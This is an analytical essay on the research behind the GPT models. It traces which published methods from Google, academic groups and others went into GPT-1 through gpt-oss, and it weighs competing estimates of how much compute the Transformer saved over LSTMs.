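Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, and omitting pre-training lowered it by 14.8. In *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, teapearce concludes from this that pre-training gave the bigger boost. But the ratio depends heavily on one task, STS-B, which has only about 5,700 training examples. Without it, the losses would be 4.8 and 9.5 points, or about one to two instead of one to nearly three. The order reverses on MNLI, where the pre-trained LSTM scored below a Transformer that had no pre-training.

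The two losses also can't be treated as shares of GPT-1's total success. The team did not test an LSTM without pre-training, so the results cannot show how much the Transformer and pre-training helped each other. The LSTM was also a fairly weak comparison. Its single layer of 2,048 units implies at most about 34 million weights outside the embeddings, if its input lists were no longer than its hidden state, while GPT-1 had 85 million. A larger LSTM might have closed some of the gap, as carefully tuned recurrent networks did in translation.

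However, the experiment compares the designs only at the scale of 2018. Much of the Transformer's advantage was that it could train efficiently on many chips, and a single small model cannot show how much this would help with thousands of times more compute. At GPT-1's scale, the evidence suggests that the training recipe contributed more than Google's network design.

Both contributions matter to the argument about openness, because OpenAI got them from published research and Google had a part in each. OpenAI used these methods to train its own model from scratch.

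### From 85 million weights to 174 billion

Later GPT models closely followed the same plan, as a count of their weights shows. Let d be the length of each token's list. In each layer, attention uses four d × d matrices, one each for queries, keys and values and one to mix the results of the heads, for a total of 4d² weights. The feed-forward network expands the list to 4d numbers and reduces it to d again, which takes another 8d² weights. Each layer therefore has about 12d² weights, ignoring some very small terms.

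For GPT-1, 12 × 768² is about 7.1 million, and 12 such layers have 85 million weights. The embeddings add roughly 31 million. The same calculation comes close to the published sizes of its successors:

| Model | Layers | d | 12d² × layers | Published size | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 12 | 768 | 85 million | about 120 million | about 5 GB |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 1.5 billion | 40 GB |
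| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 12,288 | 174 billion | 175 billion | 570 GB |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported its dimensions. GPT-3's lists are 16 times as long as GPT-1's and it has 8 times as many layers, so those layers contain 16² × 8, or 2,048, times as many weights. The smallest model in the paper has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers, the same as GPT-1.

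GPT-1 was close in size to OpenAI's earlier sentiment network. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data* lists 86,245,112 weights for the sentiment network, almost the same number as GPT-1 has in its layers. OpenAI changed the network and the training text between April 2017 and June 2018, and greatly increased the scale only afterwards.

Two designs can have the same number of weights without being identical. *mGPT* (2022), which describes a multilingual model based on GPT-3's design, notes that GPT-3 alternates ordinary attention with a sparse form, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. Even so, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) calls GPT-2 and GPT-3 "functionally similar".

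### What GPT-2, GPT-3 and human feedback added

Experiments with GPT-1 already suggested that fine-tuning might be unnecessary. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of a film review and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. This gave the right answer about 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the model to judge reviews. Similar tricks worked poorly on other tasks, such as answering questions, but results improved steadily as pre-training went on.

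Radford (2019) and five colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a larger model than the first GPT, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their main idea was that the model could learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. A user could then describe a task in the input, without a new output layer or labelled dataset. OpenAI at first withheld the full model's weights.

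GPT-2 was cheap to train by current standards. Willison's *13 posts tagged “gpt-2”* quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that training cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend $73 and about three hours training a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

GPT-3 cost far more to train. It trained on 300 billion tokens, and the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly 4,000 times GPT-1's total. In return, it became much better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay the same. Given "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, milk:", such a model can continue with "lait". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that GPT-3's performance rose faster with model size when the prompt had several examples than when it had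 one or none.

A model that continues text well can still be a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI therefore added training on human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Sutskever told Huang that this stage communicates how people want the model to behave rather than teaching it new knowledge. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), which summarizes his remarks, includes the guardrails the model should observe. Sutskever traced the technique at OpenAI to an earlier project that used reinforcement learning to play the video game Dota 2, and said that combining the technique with the GPT models produced ChatGPT.

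## What else in later GPT models came from published research?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but has kept the designs of its later flagship models secret. The best evidence of what it has used since comes from gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their architecture and cites earlier work for almost every part. Other organisations had published most of those parts first.

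### The parts of gpt-oss

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is a decoder-only Transformer with 36 layers that represents each token as a list of 2,880 numbers. It has 116.8 billion weights, but the 12d² formula would give it only about 3.6 billion if its layers were like GPT-3's.

In gpt-oss-120b, a design called mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer with 128 alternatives, called experts. A small calculation called a router scores the experts for each token, and the token passes through only the four with the highest scores. The experts hold about 98% of the model's weights, but each token uses only 5.1 billion weights, or about 4% of the total. The model can therefore store far more information than an ordinary Transformer that needs about as much computation per token.

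Inside each expert, SwiGLU replaces the rule that set negative numbers to zero in Google's 2017 network. The expert calculates two lists of numbers from the same input and uses one to scale the other. OpenAI changed the standard version slightly by limiting extreme values and adding a residual connection.

gpt-oss also has sparse attention in every second layer, where each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model accepts, this reduces the number of comparisons in the layer by a factor of about 500. The other 18 layers still compare each token with all the earlier ones.

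Grouped-query attention saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it does not have to recalculate them. gpt-oss-120b has 64 query heads per layer, but groups of eight share one set of keys and values, so it stores an eighth as many numbers as it would if each head had its own set. At two bytes per number, the 18 full-attention layers would need about 5 GB for the longest text the model can handle, instead of 39 GB. The weights take up about 65 GB, and OpenAI wanted the model to fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

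Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) replace the position numbers that GPT-1 added to each token's list. RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a pair turns 10° per token and the query and key both start as (1, 0). At positions 3 and 7, the arrows are 40° apart, and the pair adds cos 40°, or 0.77, to the score. At positions 1,003 and 1,007, it adds the same amount, because the angle between the arrows depends only on the distance between the tokens.

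When a model is trained only on short texts, its training does not cover some of the angles that distant tokens produce. YaRN, a method for extending context, slows the slowest rotations so that these angles stay within the range covered in training. It leaves the fastest rotations, which separate neighbouring tokens, almost unchanged. OpenAI used YaRN to extend the context of the full-attention layers to 131,072 tokens.

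RMSNorm is a simpler form of layer normalisation, which earlier GPT models used. It divides a list of numbers by its root mean square without first subtracting the average. For the list (3, 4), the root mean square is √((9 + 16) / 2), or about 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13).

OpenAI also added a learned number to the denominator of the softmax. Ordinary attention weights add up to 1, so every head has to take information from somewhere, even if nothing in the text is relevant. The extra number lets a head take almost nothing. OpenAI cites a blog post by Evan Miller and a paper on "attention sinks" for this idea.

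Two more borrowed methods are not parts of the network itself. Byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary, here 201,088 tokens, by repeatedly merging characters or word pieces that often occur together. FlashAttention calculates ordinary attention faster and with less memory by changing the order of the calculation.

### Who published them first

The table shows where each part came from. The countries listed for six of the parts are from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogued the published methods behind two large open-weight models.

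| Part of gpt-oss | First published | Where the authors worked | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, sparse form | 2017 | Google | United States |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Google | United States |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Google | United States |
| Sparse attention | 2019 | OpenAI | United States |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | China |
| YaRN | 2023 | Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva | United States, Switzerland |
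| RMSNorm | 2019 | University of Edinburgh | United Kingdom |
| Option to attend to nothing | 2023 | Evan Miller (blog post); MIT, Meta and others | United States |
| Byte-pair encoding for text | 2015 | University of Edinburgh | United Kingdom |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford University, University at Buffalo | United States |

Only one of the ten techniques, sparse attention, first appeared in a paper from OpenAI, and even that had a precedent in Google's 2017 paper, which proposed limiting attention to nearby tokens. The overall design is more OpenAI's own, since gpt-oss builds on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

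A few people wrote much of the work in the table. Noam Shazeer, the Transformer author who left Google for OpenAI in 2026, wrote the SwiGLU paper and was lead author on the mixture-of-experts paper. He also wrote a 2019 paper on multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise between that and the original design. Rico Sennrich co-wrote both Edinburgh papers.

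Some of these "first" publications also built on earlier work. For example, researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Google's 2017 paper showed how to run only a few experts at a time in a very large language model.

OpenAI has since reused the design in Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text so that other software can remove it (OpenAI, 2026). It has 1.5 billion weights, of which 50 million are active for each token, and it combines rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention and 128 experts per layer in much the same way.

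### Counts across many models

OpenAI's choices for one model may be unusual. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) looked for published innovations in ten large language models. They took candidates from a survey of the field and kept the 26 that at least one of the models had adopted and that had at least one author at a company. They treated the earliest paper they could find for each innovation as its origin.

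As of June 2023, the ten models were the largest by training compute among those with enough public documentation. They included Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and three Chinese models, but none from OpenAI. *Who is leading in AI?* left out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because too little was public about which innovations they used, according to its appendix.

Google originated 14 of the innovations, OpenAI five and Meta three. Models adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times, counting one adoption for each innovation a model used. Google's figures exclude DeepMind, which the researchers counted separately.

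Cottier and colleagues called their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and asked readers to treat this part of the study with particular caution. Google's total, for instance, depends on what counts as a separate innovation. Three of its 14 innovations come from *Attention Is All You Need*: the Transformer, its encoder-decoder form and its sine-wave position numbers. Two more come from the paper on generating Wikipedia articles. But counting each of these two papers as one innovation would remove at most 30 adoptions, since no innovation can have more than ten. Google would still have at least 25, against OpenAI's 19.

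Three researchers at the University of Toronto invented layer normalisation. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, also worked at Google. The study leaves out purely academic work and ranks only companies, so this largely Canadian invention appears as Google's.

The origin of an innovation can also be uncertain. Most large models now normalise each list of numbers before a layer's calculations rather than after. Cottier and colleagues credit a Facebook paper with this change, while Nvidia's researchers cited GPT-2 and Google's BERT. Meta and OpenAI would swap places in the ranking if prompting with examples did not count as an innovation.

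Barnett's newer catalogue lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. It gives a country for each innovation but not a company, so it cannot be used to update the comparison between Google and OpenAI. Of the 36, 22 are purely American, six Chinese and three British. Seven of the 36 came from academic researchers.

The Chinese share is probably too high, as Barnett points out, because developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the six Chinese entries are methods DeepSeek developed and used in its own model. The sixth is RoPE, which Llama 3 also uses. Neither count can include methods that companies kept secret, which may be among their most valuable.

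### BERT, Chinchilla and chain-of-thought

Some of the most influential papers from Google and DeepMind did not supply a part that one could point to inside GPT.

Google published BERT in October 2018, four months after GPT-1. BERT keeps the Transformer's encoder, while GPT keeps the decoder. Google trained BERT by hiding about 15% of the tokens in a text and having the network predict them from the words on both sides, as in "She went to the ___ to buy bread." For comparison, Google made one version the same size as GPT-1, and that version scored higher than GPT-1 on a broad set of language tests.

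Google also released BERT's weights. Anyone with a modest GPU could download them and fine-tune the model to sort emails or answer questions about a document, without paying for pre-training. This helped make pre-training followed by fine-tuning the normal way to build language software. But BERT was poorly suited to writing text, and OpenAI continued with next-token prediction. Privacy Filter combines the two approaches. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token, then changed the mask so that each token could draw on 128 tokens on either side.

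DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, from March 2022, examined how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. OpenAI's scaling laws, published in 2020, had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. In practice this meant roughly 20 tokens of text per weight.

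By that standard GPT-3 was much too large for its training text, with fewer than two tokens per weight. Let N be the number of weights and 20N the number of tokens. At six operations per weight per token, DeepMind's rule gives this size for the compute that GPT-3 used:

6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10²³, so N ≈ 51 billion

OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third the size of GPT-3 on about a trillion tokens, and it would also have been much cheaper to run. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla outperformed its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, for about the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) credits this rebalancing with most of the measured efficiency gain that did not come from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

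In January 2022, Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting. The user includes a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model then writes out its own intermediate steps before answering. The method doesn't change the network or its weights. On a set of school maths problems that OpenAI had published, it raised PaLM's accuracy from about 18% to 57%. The Google team tested the method on GPT-3 as well as on Google's own models.

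OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to make models reason in steps without such examples. Users of gpt-oss can set how long it reasons. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% without tools at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest. OpenAI trained it with techniques similar to those behind its closed model o3, but has not published the full method. OpenAI therefore took the idea of chain-of-thought from public research and developed it further in private.

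### What Google and the United States received

Google also benefited from OpenAI's papers. BERT followed GPT-1 in pre-training a Transformer on unlabelled text and fine-tuning it for each task. Chain-of-thought prompting extended the in-context learning that OpenAI had demonstrated with GPT-3. Training on human feedback came from a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, published on 12 June 2017, the same day as the Transformer paper.

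Cottier and colleagues add another example, instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They credit it to OpenAI and count Google's PaLM among the models that adopted it. But Google researchers had published a method under that name in September 2021, six months before the OpenAI paper they cite, so Google may have been following its own work.

American developers also took important methods from abroad. Attention came from Bremen and Montréal, and layer normalisation from Toronto. Of the 24 innovations that Barnett links to Llama 3, five came entirely from other countries: RMSNorm and byte-pair encoding from Britain, RoPE from China, a standard training algorithm from Germany, and a technique for dividing training among many chips from Canada. A sixth, Chinchilla's rule, came partly from Britain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists RoPE and layer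 normalisation among the critical advances in language models.

Small research groups could make such contributions because the experiments needed little compute. Barnett estimates that the RoPE experiments took about 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, not much more than training GPT-1, and those for RMSNorm about 1.4 × 10²⁰. These figures leave out unreported failed attempts. Even so, about half of the 36 innovations could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Small groups may not be able to keep contributing in this way, since the compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

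RoPE matters most for the argument about openness. Its inventors in Shenzhen improved how the Transformer represents position, which they could study because Google had published the design. They published their improvement, and Meta and OpenAI both used it. Google's openness therefore brought American companies at least one useful method from China. DeepSeek-V3 also uses RoPE, along with six methods that Barnett classifies as purely American, so the exchange helped Chinese developers too.

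### What remains secret

OpenAI chose what to reveal in gpt-oss, and may have built the model from well-known parts so that releasing it would reveal nothing new about the network. The newest GPT models, such as the GPT-6 family that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, could contain unpublished designs, and outsiders cannot tell how many.

Published parts were still enough for a strong model by 2025 standards. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% without tools, close to the 81.4% of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. The gap was wider on repairing real software, where gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and o4-mini scored 68.1%.

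But the parts alone do not explain these scores. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described gpt-oss as "the result of billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025). Much of that research probably went into the training data and the reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not disclosed either in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The model card gives little more about the data than its main subjects and a total of "trillions of tokens", which is too vague even to show whether OpenAI followed DeepMind's rule.

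## How much did the Transformer matter, and would GPT have come without the paper?

OpenAI tested GPT-1 with an LSTM in place of the Transformer at only one model size, so the result could not show how much the Transformer mattered for the much larger models that followed. One later study found that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 7. Another put the factor at about 350 for large models of 2023. If the second figure is right, Google's rivals could not easily have made up for not having the paper by buying more chips.

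### Measuring a design by the compute it saves

Both studies report a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a certain score and a Transformer needs 10¹⁸, the gain is 8. A developer who switches can reach the same score with an eighth of the compute or, if the gain holds at larger scale, use the same compute to train a model that would have needed eight times as much with an LSTM.

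The Transformer's measured efficiency gain depends heavily on which older method it is compared with. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculates a 61-fold reduction in training compute relative to the LSTM translator that Sutskever's team built in 2014. That translator took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Google's base Transformer reached the same English-to-French performance about a fifth of the way through its training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The reduction was 9-fold relative to GNMT, which was only a year older than the Transformer and already used attention. Much of the 61-fold gain therefore came from improvements in translation made between 2014 and 2016.

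### An average over published models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathers test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Of these, 103 were Transformers and most of the rest were recurrent networks. It records each model's loss, the average of −log P over a test text, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

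They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training text and date. In simplified form it is:

L = s × (A / N^α + B / D^β)

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, both adjusted upwards for later models to reflect better methods. A, B, α and β are constants. In the best fit, the factor s is 0.954 for Transformers and 1 for every other design, so a Transformer's loss was 4.6% below that of another network with the same size, training text and date.

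Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so by this formula a developer without the Transformer would have needed 7.2 times the compute to get the same 4.6% reduction. The 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7 times, so the data are compatible with either a modest improvement or a very large one.

The same analysis suggests that better methods halved the compute needed for a given loss about every eight months. Over nine years, this compounds to a factor of around 22,000, or 14.4 doublings. The Transformer's 7.2-fold gain is 2.8 doublings, about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of progress. Ho's team warned that they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data. They also thought that a fifth might be too low if the Transformer had made it easier to use more compute effectively.

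### Training both designs at several sizes

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, relies on experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The largest model was about a quarter the size of GPT-1.

The LSTM had a single layer and mostly used settings that Melis and others had published in 2017. The group changed those settings where that helped the LSTM. For example, they turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, and the loss of one test model fell from 6.5 to 5.9. The Transformer used several of the newer parts found in gpt-oss, including rotary position embeddings, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. For each design, the group separately tuned the learning rate, which controls how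 much each training step changes the weights.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, so the gap between the designs more than tripled over a small improvement. Both losses are poor by current standards, corresponding to typical probabilities of about 0.5% and 1.2% for the correct token.

For each design, Gundlach's group fitted a curve of this form:

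L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the Transformer's loss above 1.9, but only 14% of the LSTM's. To match a tenfold increase for the Transformer, the LSTM needs an increase of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24-fold. The ratio of the LSTM's required compute to the Transformer's therefore grows about 2.4 times with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

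To check whether this difference came from modern features rather than Google's design, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer that replaced four of those features with older ones, close to those of 2017. Its exponent was almost the same, at 0.089, and it needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern version. Multiplying the savings measured for each feature separately would have given a factor of 3.55. The group compared testing features separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than in a Model T. Nearly all of the growing advantage came with the design Google published.

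The group then extended the curves to roughly 10²² operations, the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimated that all the improvements they considered gave a total gain over an LSTM of a factor of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. The remaining factor of about 9.5 comes from Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between weights and text, from mixture of experts, and from smaller changes.

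Since 352 is only about a tenth of 3,360, it may seem odd to credit the Transformer with most of the progress. But the gains multiply: 352 × 9.5 is about 3,360. The fair way to divide a product is by logarithms, which amounts to counting doublings. A factor of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, and 352 is 8.5 of them:

log 352 / log 3,360 = 2.55 / 3.53 = 0.72

On this scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the progress that Gundlach's group measured.

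### Why one study says a fifth and the other 72%

| Study | Old method | Where the gain applies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | LSTM translator of 2014 | English-to-French translation | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT | English-to-French translation | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly recurrent networks | 10²² operations | 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly recurrent networks | 10²⁵ operations | 7.2 |
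| Gundlach and colleagues | Single-layer LSTM | Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Single-layer LSTM | Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Single-layer LSTM | Compute of 2023, extrapolated | 352 |

The studies differ mainly in how they treat scale. Ho's formula applies the same percentage reduction in loss to every Transformer, so the gain hardly changes between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. If the true gain grows with compute, this formula will average it over many small models. It may also attribute part of the growth to the passage of time, since Transformers became larger every year. Ho's team tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted new data almost as well as the version they chose. The published results were apparently too noisy to settle the question.

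The totals also include different things. Ho's 22,000 includes improvements in training data, which the team could not separate from improvements in method, while the 3,360 covers only a list of particular methods. Again on a log scale, Gundlach's 352 for the Transformer is 59% of Ho's larger total. So the disagreement comes mostly from the estimates of the Transformer's own gain, and less from what the totals include.

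Gundlach's group writes that Ho's team had estimated a 60-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, and describes its own small-scale result as much lower. The 60-fold figure seems to be a mistake. Ho's team estimated a 7.2-fold gain, and mentioned 61 only as an example from Hernandez and Brown, who compared translation systems three years apart. The two studies therefore agree closely for small models, at 7.2 and 7.9, and differ only about large ones.

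Ho's method also has a weakness that experiments avoid. The formula treats all models from the same date as equally well made, although some laboratories have better methods than others and may also train on different amounts of text. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) compared the fitted value of extra data with results from controlled experiments. He initially estimated that the formula overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The same bias would probably inflate the 7.2, because Ho's team used the same fit to convert a reduction in loss into compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his team's paper.

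### How far to trust the extrapolation

In the same post, Ho described Gundlach's method as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Judging by its size and training text, the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ operations to train, while the figure of 352 applies at about 100,000 times as many. Even the 29-fold gap depends partly on the fitted curve, since an LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss of 4.4, more than the largest one used.

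Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result over such a large range of compute. When the group changed the difference between the exponents by ±25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other improvements stay at 9.5, the Transformer's part would range from about 50 to about 3,800. Its share of the doublings is much more stable, at 64% to 78%. The group assumed that mixture of experts is worth a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites a later estimate of 7 at 10²² operations, which would reduce the Transformer's share to about 63%.

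The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have done little of this for LSTMs. Gundlach's group accepts that better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. The group did try a two-layer LSTM, which was worse at every size.

Their LSTM also had no attention, although attention had been public since 2014. *Single Headed Attention RNN* (Merity, 2019) shows how much this can matter. Merity, an independent researcher, used a single GPU to train an LSTM on 100 million characters of Wikipedia data. The network needed 1.330 bits per character without attention and 1.076 with one attention head, close to the 1.06 of a Transformer with somewhat fewer weights. Larger Transformers did better, at 0.99. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of attention, because Merity did not tune the version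 without it, and another group's LSTM had reached 1.146. The 352 is thus a gain over a plain LSTM, and the gain over the best available alternative was probably smaller.

The Transformer's main practical advantage is that chips can do more of its work at once, which a count of operations leaves out. Chen and colleagues built a recurrent translator that needed about 10% fewer operations per sentence than the big Transformer, but each GPU trained it on only 30 sentence pairs per second, compared with 50 for the Transformer. To finish in about the same time, Chen's team used 32 GPUs for the recurrent network and 16 for the Transformer.

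Other evidence on scale is mixed. Gundlach's group cites a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, in which Transformers also improved faster than LSTMs as speech models grew. But Bansal and others (2022) found that in translation, pure Transformers and hybrids that included an LSTM improved at similar rates with more data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that the effect of later changes to the attention calculation also depends on scale: they did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, but larger models benefit from them.

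Better training data may have mattered as much as any of this. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in model design from GPT-2 onwards with changes in the available text. It attributes most of the gain to data but warns against a naive reading of that result. But GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison excludes the switch from LSTMs and can't show that the switch mattered less.

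The Transformer's advantage therefore probably grows with compute, since the curves separate clearly within or near the range that Gundlach's group tested. The figure of 352 is much less certain. For a large model in 2023, a gain of 50 would fit the evidence about as well as a gain of several hundred.

### Why a free method can favour the largest developers

Suppose two laboratories, one with 10,000 times as much compute as the other, read *Attention Is All You Need* on the same day and switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If the smaller laboratory gains a factor of 8 in compute efficiency, Gundlach's exponents imply that the larger one gains a factor of nearly 300. Both laboratories benefit, but the gap between them grows. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each laboratory's model, the larger laboratory's lead rises from a factor of 10,000 to about 350,000.

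Gundlach and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that progress of this kind has helped large developers more than small ones. This conclusion does not apply to every published method. Changing the training algorithm, for instance, gave about the same gain at every size they tried, as did the package of modern parts in their Transformer.

Small laboratories may also find it harder to recognise a method whose benefits grow with scale. In a small experiment, it may look no better than a well-tuned older method, and a researcher without access to more compute has no reason to persist. Forethought suggests that extra compute can therefore substitute for judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

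The argument against restricting open release assumes that sharing helped American builders more than their rivals. This could be true even though everyone could read the paper, because the gains depended on scale, and American companies would have gained most if they had the most compute. But by the same reasoning, a Chinese company with more compute than its American competitors would gain more from the next open discovery of this kind.

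### If Google had kept the design secret

Google could have used the Transformer in its own products without publishing anything. GPT might then have arrived later, or come from another organisation or a different design, though people who credit openness for GPT often imply that it would not exist.

There is little evidence that GPT would never have come without the paper. Much of the Transformer was already public by 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* cites earlier systems that used self-attention to answer questions about a text, to summarise, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It also mentions a few systems that used attention without a recurrent network.

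Facebook came even closer. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, published the ConvS2S translator in May 2017, a month before Google's paper. Stacking its convolutional layers extends their range, so that six layers with a width of five cover 25 words. Like the Transformer, ConvS2S could train on a whole sentence at once, and the two had these other features in common:

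- It added a list of numbers for each word's position to the list for the word itself.
- It used residual connections throughout.
- Its decoder could not see later words during training.
- Every decoder layer calculated attention over the source sentence by multiplying lists of numbers, with softmax to turn the scores into weights.

Facebook's "Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning" lacked attention among the words of the same sentence and multiple attention heads. Google's "Attention Is All You Need" cited it for its learned position embeddings. Facebook had released its code and trained models, so anyone could have added the two missing features.

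Pre-training did not depend on the Transformer either, since Dai and Le, OpenAI's sentiment team, and Howard and Ruder had all done it with LSTMs. Without the Transformer, a pre-trained language model that people could adapt to many tasks would almost certainly still have appeared around 2018, because Howard and Ruder's LSTM model came out that year.

Merity asked the same question in 2019, imagining a world in which the Transformer's inventors "decided not to publish their work". He thought research would probably have moved to other designs rather than stalled until somebody reinvented multi-head attention. He built an LSTM with one attention head to show that the field could have gone another way. But he built it after 2017, with a feed-forward layer modelled on the Transformer's and the same basic attention calculation. Chen's recurrent translator also borrowed multi-head attention from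 the Transformer and followed it in using layer normalisation. Both models show that recurrent networks could compete once their designers had seen Google's paper, but they are weaker evidence about what people would have built without it.

One better reason to think GPT would have come later is that a first attempt at a Transformer could easily have failed. Gundlach's group found it nearly impossible to scale one up with large batches of examples and stochastic gradient descent, the simplest standard training algorithm. Most of the best LSTMs of the time used that algorithm or another called RMSProp. A researcher who replaced recurrence with attention but kept familiar settings might have seen poor results and moved on. Even with Google's code, Chen's team reported that the network's performance depended heavily on two details of where it normalises its numbers.

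The compute estimates roughly indicate how long the delay could have been. Gundlach's group puts the growth in compute for leading models at 4.2 times a year. At that rate, developers who stayed with plain LSTMs would need about four years to make up a factor of 352, under three years for a factor of 50, and about 16 months for Ho's 7.2. But developers would not have stayed with plain LSTMs for years, so the delay could have been much shorter. It could also have been longer, since Transformers made good use of compute, which may be partly why companies bought so much of it.

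Without the Transformer paper, a model like GPT-1 would have been delayed the least, because its results came more from pre-training than from the Transformer. The delay would have been longest for GPT-3 and its successors, because they needed thousands of times more compute than GPT-1.

A secret Transformer would also have become harder to miss over time. Forethought points out that if nobody had discovered it by 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times more efficient instead of 1,000. Those numbers rely on the uncertain extrapolation, but the reasoning holds for smaller ones. In 2017, when the advantage was far smaller, Google's base model had already beaten every earlier German translation system after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs, so anyone who trained a working version would have noticed the improvement.

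Google would also have had trouble keeping the design secret. A note on the paper's first page shows that two of its eight authors, Aidan Gomez and Illia Polosukhin, did the work at Google but gave addresses elsewhere, one at the University of Toronto. All eight eventually left. A company can forbid departing staff to take code, but it cannot make them forget the most valuable thing they learned, that attention works without recurrence. Merity believed that people usually find cheaper ways of doing something "once we know it's possible". If so, a single well-informed recruit could have saved a rival many failed experiments. No one can say when this would have happened, because the paper was published and nobody needed to learn the design that way.

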